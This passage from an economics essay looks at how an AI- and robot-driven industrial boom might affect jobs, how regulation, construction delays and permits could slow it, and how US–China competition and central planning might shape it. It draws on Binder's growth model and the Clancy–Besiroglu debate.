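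Many people would find work in the boom. Binder thinks factories would plausibly hire more human workers while it lasted, because idle plants would reopen before there were enough robots to staff them. Construction would need people most. It would have to grow from 4.7 per cent of American output to nearly 20 per cent. The industry employs about 8 million people today, and would need more than 30 million if people did all the extra work by today's methods. Wages for building work would probably rise sharply.

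The hiring might not last long. Twenty million robots that worked as well as people and ran almost nonstop could do the work of about 80 million full-time employees, roughly half the American workforce. In the model's fastest scenario, there are that many robots after about four years. Delays would make these jobs last longer. A worker who retrained as an electrician in the first year might earn very well for several years and then face competition from machines that cost a tenth as much.

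### Rules and public resistance

Rules can postpone the start of growth, reduce investment or lower the growth rate itself. Under the formula for the automated sector, a five-year ban on factory robots delays the doubling by five years, while a tax that cuts investment in the sector by 90 per cent delays it by less than four. But if a government allows power capacity to grow by only 5 per cent a year, energy output takes 14 years to double, however many robots the country has.

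Slow construction could have a similar effect. In Binder's model, with as much investment as the economy can use, the first doubling of energy takes 2.4 years with no delay and 5.6 years with an average delay of one year. The doubling time rises roughly in a straight line with the delay. If that held for delays longer than a year, the first doubling would take about twelve years with an average delay of three years, which is growth of 6 per cent a year. That would be unusually fast for a rich country, but some poorer countries have grown faster without robots.

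Waiting for permission is less damaging than slow building, because an application ties up almost no steel. A company that foresaw the demand could apply for a hundred sites and start work on each as soon as it was approved. Permits would then delay the boom only at the start. But they would keep slowing it if officials could process only a certain number a year, or if objections became more frequent as more factories went up.

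The second possibility seems quite likely to me to be the more serious obstacle.

An economy that doubled every two years would need to build as many mines, factories and power lines in the next two years as it had ever built. Mortgages and building repairs would be getting more expensive at the same time, so people would have reason to object to the construction. Those who had lost their jobs, or expected to, would have another reason.

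Nuclear power is a useful precedent. For more than thirty years after 1978, no American company began building a new reactor, because of high costs, regulation and public opposition. France built reactors and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. The United States was not forced to follow, because it could burn coal and gas instead at little disadvantage.

### Competition between countries

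Binder argues that rules could slow an industrial explosion but that stopping one would be very hard, because a society would give up far more by refusing robots than by refusing nuclear reactors. If one American state banned robots, factories would move to another. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. An agreement between the two countries would also have to stop every other country from importing or developing robots for as long as they were tempted to.

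The gap in energy output would widen slowly at first, then very quickly. Suppose one country limits its energy growth to 5 per cent a year and another invests half of its output with a half-year construction delay. After four years, the first produces about 1.2 times as much energy as it did at the start, and the second almost twice as much. After ten years, the first produces 1.6 times as much and the second probably more than ten times. Voters and governments would therefore see a rival pulling ahead for several years before the gap became overwhelming.

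Smaller differences in saving would also compound. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might force its people to save more than they wanted.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage. If they did, a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Such a state could order land clearances, hold down consumption and build a power station before the station had customers, much like the planner in the model. China would also start closer to the fastest-growing mix, since it makes more than half of the world's steel and nearly all of its humanoid robots.

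Central planning has usually worked badly because planners lacked information that prices provide. A reader who commented on the podcast argued that AI might work out for itself what it takes to make a chair, but would find it much harder to learn how much a particular person wanted the chair or was willing to work for it. This suggests that AI planning would suit the early build-up better than the later economy, because demand for steel and turbines depends mostly on engineering, while demand for consumer goods depends on what people like.

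### Delay or lasting slowness

If the returns are as high as Binder calculates, most obstacles only delay growth. Investors who wait will see others profit, and regulators will eventually grant permits. Nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that uncertainty is larger than the few extra years factories might take to adopt it. Staff at Epoch AI said on a podcast that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected had not appeared so far. That is encouraging for software, which companies can adopt quickly, but it is weak evidence of how soon towns will accept industrial plants such as copper smelters.

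Growth could stay slow if several obstacles lasted and made each other worse. Poor robots would keep returns low, so investors would wait, and without investment the robots would improve more slowly. Long construction delays and a cap on new power stations could hold growth to a few per cent a year even once the robots were good. Each country would need a reason to keep its limits while others grew, which is easiest to imagine if the major powers all feared the same thing, such as losing control of the machines.

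In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy doubts that growth models are reliable so far beyond historical experience, because a simplification that is harmless at ordinary growth rates might be badly wrong at 30 per cent a year. Besiroglu answers that growth has accelerated before and is much faster now than before the industrial revolution. Both points apply to the 71-industry model, which omits strikes, bankruptcies and elections. These would matter most during the first doubling, when prices would be high, the gains would be small and a government could still stop the build-up with little loss.
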